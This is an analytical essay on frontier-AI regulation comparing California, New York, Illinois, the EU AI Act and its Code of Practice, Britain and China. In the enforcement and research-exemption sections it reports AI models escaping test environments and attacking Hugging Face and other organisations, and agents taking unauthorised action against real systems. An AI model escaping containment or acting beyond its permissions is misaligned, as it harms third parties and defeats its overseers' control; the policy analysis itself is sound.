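The main duty in each law is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

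A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But California's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not use them against a smaller one that failed to report an incident.

New York is slightly stricter on several points. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California asks how the developer "approaches" it. Developers report on internal use every three months by default. Changing that schedule requires the New York office's agreement, while in California a developer can choose any reasonable schedule.

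IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE bill would have let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Illinois went furthest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public agencies.

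### What the state laws leave out

A large developer could release the flaw-finding model in all three states without anyone's approval. In California it would have to publish a transparency report by the time it released the model, but the law does not forbid the release even if the report describes a serious risk. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable.

The Californian and New York laws may not count the model's most likely misuse as a catastrophic risk. Both use the same thresholds as the July FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). Expert-level help from the model is enough for biological and other such weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the gang directed the attack itself and used the model for technical help,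 the attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage and still fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition. SB 1047 had covered attacks by the model itself and also cases where it gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

The definition of a reportable incident has a similar gap. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of its weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the California and New York laws, the theft by itself is reportable only once it causes death or injury. A gang could steal the flaw-finding model and keep it for months before the law required the developer to tell the state.

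Developers also write their own safety standards. The advocacy group ARI argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. California lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An Illinois audit could reveal that a company ignored its framework, but a company with an undemanding framework could still pass.

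Most leading developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, but a large developer that breaks its own published rules can now face a penalty in California. The reports should also give legislators evidence about what has gone wrong inside the companies. They had little such evidence when they had to choose thresholds in 2024.

California's threshold could become outdated before legislators use that evidence. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to enact them. The Center for Data Innovation expects definitions in different laws to diverge. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a single definition based on dangerous capabilities.

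### Federal preemption

The states passed these laws under their general power to protect public health and safety, but the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can expressly override, or preempt, a state law. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones. Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, so there is little federal law for the state laws to conflict with.

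SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. California can let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard, and developers may remove national security information from anything they publish.

Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws before most of these existed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed that December.

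On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband funding. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act eight days later. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself preempt any state law, so developers still have to comply with the state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes. The funding threat is also legally weak, because an agency generally needs authority from Congress to attach a new condition to a grant.

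The administration could argue that presidents have sometimes displaced state law without a statute. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law interfered with agreements President Clinton had made with Germany and other countries over Holocaust claims. But an order about domestic AI policy is not an agreement with a foreign government. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let a memorandum from President George W. Bush override Texas's rules on criminal appeals, even though the memorandum concerned a ruling by an international court.

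Congress remains the more serious threat to the state laws, although the main bills before it in early December would leave stronger ones in place. Much will depend on the wording of any final statute. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the statute allowed states to demand more, but not if it barred them from adding to the national rule.

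### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce between states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can also fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The December 2025 order named interstate commerce as a possible ground for suing states over their AI laws.

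Developers can object that the three laws affect their conduct nationwide, since a company writes one safety framework and releases one model for the whole country. The pork industry made a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. The ban applied wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge, holding that a state law is not invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

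SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It applies equally to developers from every state, and by Newsom's count in 2024, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Much of the burden therefore falls on California's own industry, so the law is unlikely to be protecting that industry from outsiders. Illinois cannot make that argument as easily, and the audits it requires cost more than publishing a document, but its law also treats local and outside developers alike.

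The case against the state laws would be stronger if their requirements conflicted. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. The AI laws do not conflict in this way, since a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws as a de facto national standard.

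A state law that banned the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, would be more vulnerable to this challenge. A developer that sells access to a model could try to block customers in one state, but a developer that publishes the weights online cannot keep them from people in just one state. California would in effect be deciding whether anyone in the country could download the model. The state could reply that it has a strong local interest in the ban because a pathogen or cyberattack that originated elsewhere could still harm people in California.

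### Challenges to disclosure duties

Companies may have better prospects under the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law probably forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects.

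States have more freedom to require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own product. A model's release date and the languages it supports clearly qualify. A developer's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion on a disputed question. California could answer that the assessment concerns the safety of a product, and that the developer chooses its own methods and conclusions.

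In December 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California over a different disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. The trade secrets argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The compelled speech argument could be stronger, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish judgements about risk as well as facts.

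## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, compared with other jurisdictions

California, New York and Illinois mostly let developers set their own safety standards. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and protect them from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU based the Act on its authority over the single market, whereas American officials have relied mainly on security statutes.

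### How a law about uses came to cover models

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) traces the AI Act to a Commission white paper of February 2020. The draft that followed in April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. It required chatbots to disclose that they were machines and left most other software alone. A bank's loan software would have been high-risk, but the draft had no category for a general-purpose model inside it.

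That omission became hard to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU's legislators were still negotiating. A developer whose model had no particular purpose could have avoided the high-risk rules, leaving the firms that built products on the model responsible for flaws they could not see or fix.

Member governments proposed extending some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament proposed separate duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. A compromise that December put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable, and left the details to a code of practice.

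The Act therefore has two main parts:

| | Rules for high-risk AI systems | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers them | The system's intended use | The model's generality, then its capabilities or reach |
| Who has the main duties | The system's provider and the organisations using it | The model's developer |
| When they apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 |
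| Who enforces them | Mostly national authorities | The Commission |

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in its Digital Omnibus of July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Rules for uses such as hiring now start in December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, so those duties, which legislators added to the Act late, took effect before the high-risk rules.

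The Omnibus also added a ban that combines the two approaches. A provider may not release an AI system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Developers may still build the underlying ability, but they may not release it without adequate safeguards.

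### Which models the Act covers

Article 3(63) of the *EU AI Act* (AGORA's copy, 2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. The definition mentions self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, but does not require it.

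Generality is hard to measure, so officials have again turned to size. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats a recital, or explanatory passage, under which models with at least a billion parameters trained this way on a large amount of data should count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a different test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech does not count, because its abilities are too narrow. In practice the guidelines bind only the Commission, and the EU's courts have the last word on what the Act means.

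The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies heavier duties to models with "systemic risk". Its recitals give examples of that risk, including help with biological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations. According to the recitals, this total includes the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. American lawmakers have differed on whether to count these.

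A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that a model will meet it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to give notice before training is complete. According to the recitals, early notice matters most for open-weight models because the rules are harder to enforce once people have downloaded them.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption. For example, a company might use 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient training run and end up with a model well behind its rivals. It can then send the Commission test results to argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The legal test is still the model's capability, but exceeding the compute threshold puts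 the burden of proof on the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This could bring in a small model that acquired its abilities through distillation, or one that performs well mainly because it spends longer on each question. The criteria in Annex XIII include parameters, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach, which is presumed to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could qualify partly because many firms depend on it, so this route depends less purely on capability than the compute threshold does. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed reasons.

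The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although Parliament or the member governments can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. California's legislature has to pass a bill to change its threshold. So far the Commission has not used this power. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives a threshold of 10^25, even though many models were expected to exceed it this year.

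### What developers must do

Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The duty to inform other firms entitles a company that sells medical scan-reading software in Europe to details about the underlying model. The FDA would leave model developers to disclose those details voluntarily. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, unless the model has systemic risk.

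For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the weights and the computers that hold them. The evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming).

The EU's rules would cover the flaw-finding model from the discussion of state laws more fully than California's would. Its developer would have to address the risk of a criminal gang using it for technical help, even if humans directed every step of the attack. California's definition of catastrophic risk largely does not cover that case.

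But the Act does not require developers to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. It also does not expressly ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, a ban SB 1047 would have imposed. A developer that released a model with a serious risk it could not reduce would probably violate its duty to "mitigate", but the Act does not specify how much risk is too much.

### The Code of Practice

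The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer that signs it commits to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance how much risk it will accept, and sending a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the risk exceeds the acceptable level, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

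The developer still sets that level, as in the three American states, but the Commission can question whether it satisfies Article 55, while California can generally penalise a large developer only for failing to publish or follow its framework. The Code sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer would have to report stolen weights under the Code even if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone.

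OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company may legally refuse to sign, but it must then show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

Signing a code of practice does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The Omnibus recitals say such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Formal European technical standards would create that presumption for the duties they cover. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

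### A power over the single market

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, the EU's treaty power to harmonise national laws for the single market. According to the recitals, differing national rules on AI could fragment that market and leave companies unsure of their obligations. A few rules on police use of personal data rest on Article 16, which covers data protection.

This legal basis gives the Commission authority over models that companies offer in Europe, wherever the models are developed. It would not support a security order like the one against Anthropic in June. The EU has export rules for civilian goods with military uses, but it adopted them under its trade powers, and national authorities decide on licences.

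Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sold a model to both an army and the public would not be exempt from the model rules, because the model would not be exclusively military.

Article 114 has limits too. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising, ruling that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law based on Article 114 must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. Since then the court has upheld many laws that also protect health or consumers. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill argued in 2011 that the court's rulings had become a "drafting guide" that showed legislators which justifications to write into a law.

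The criticism applies fairly well to the rules on systemic risk. A duty to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen has more to do with public safety than trade, and the recitals say only that some countries had "explored" national AI rules. But the court lets the EU prevent obstacles to trade that are likely to arise, and countries had shown they might act alone. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT while neighbouring countries did not. A challenge to the Act's legal basis would therefore probably fail, though a company could bring one when contesting a fine.

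Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the 2021 draft, by harmonising the rules, might prevent member countries from protecting their citizens more strongly. The final recitals partly support this concern, because they bar countries from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows such restrictions. A member country would find it harder to set up its own licensing scheme for powerful models than California would, because Congress has not yet overridden the state.

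Developers can also rely on rights to free expression and to conduct a business. European judges usually ask whether a restriction on these rights is proportionate to its purpose. This test is often easier for a government to pass than strict scrutiny in the United States.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model. It can ask to use the model through its programming interface or to see its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model in the EU, or withdraw it from the market.

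The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's role to many products that a developer builds on its own model, such as chatbots. For these products, the office can inspect business premises in the EU, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. Medical devices and some other sensitive uses stay with national authorities. One office can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model behind it, which should make it harder for a developer to blame one for the other's faults.

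The first test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies.

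*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

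Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was also trying to find out whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Publicly, it said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the research exemption covers the escapes

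Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its release or first use. Both incidents happened during testing, so the companies have a straightforward defence if the models were not yet on the European market. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reads the exemption as covering everything before any deployment, including pretraining and later refinement. It is less certain that the exemption applies when a developer uses a general-purpose model internally.

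The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent attacking Hugging Face was acting in the real world, but OpenAI had meant to keep its models in a closed environment. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the boundary between laboratory work and real-world testing is often blurred. Even so, an accidental escape would be hard to describe as a real-world trial.

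Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release. According to Stanciuc's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covered everything that happened before release, the reference to development would have much less effect.

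The companies can answer that the two provisions are compatible. A developer would take on the duties in Article 55 only when it released a model, and would then have to show that it had dealt with risks arising during development. This reading gives both provisions some effect, but it would leave a dangerous model unregulated as long as the developer did not release it.

The outcome may depend on which models escaped. The exemption for testing before release would not cover a model already on the market. A new version of a released model is a harder case. The Commission's guidelines treat later refinement of the same pretrained model as part of a single life cycle, which would help the Commission argue that the model was already on the market. A developer could reply that the version in the test had abilities no customer had used.

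To settle the question, some lawmakers and legal experts were asking in September whether the EU should update the Act to cover risks from models still in testing (MLex, 2026). The change would need careful wording, because many researchers already find the Act too broad. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that its exceptions often fail to account for how AI research works. Requiring secure test environments only for the most capable models would address the summer's incidents without burdening a university laboratory that trains small ones.

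### Britain and China

In 2023 the British government decided to rely on its existing regulators to oversee AI. It asked them to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields, but gave them no new powers. The medical regulator is responsible for a hospital's stroke software and the financial regulator for a bank's use of AI, but neither has general authority over a model that both the hospital and the bank use.

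Britain also has an AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with developers' cooperation. In July 2026 the institute disclosed ten evaluation runs in which it had recorded a total of 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot order a developer to hold back a model.

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A company that only uses the same model internally does not have to file.

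The Chinese system includes capability testing, but mostly tests what a model is willing to say. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on a set of questions the service should not answer. The risks it lists include political subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The tests are a weak check on an ability such as finding software flaws, because they focus on content and the duty to run them arises from offering a service to the public.

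### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without one. It counts a developer as frontier if outside estimates put one of its models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. By that test, neither France, where Mistral is based, nor Canada, where Cohere is based, has a frontier developer.

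The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals as they stood on 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision separately. They looked at four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. Where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject, they recorded that too.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects. Eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision on each. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU had a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models.

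Prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. This shows how unusual the EU's approach still is, though counting provisions treats a vague sentence in a strategy the same as an enforceable duty. Several countries may move closer to the EU. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, were drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers.

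These governments have limited leverage over developers abroad, and the June 2026 order showed how quickly the US government could cut their citizens off from American models. EU rules might protect them indirectly if developers apply the same safeguards everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether developers will do so. One view is that they will give European customers fuller documentation but leave the model itself unchanged. The other is that the Code of Practice requires safety measures in the model, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for safeguards that developers train into a model than for filters, which they can switch on or off by country.
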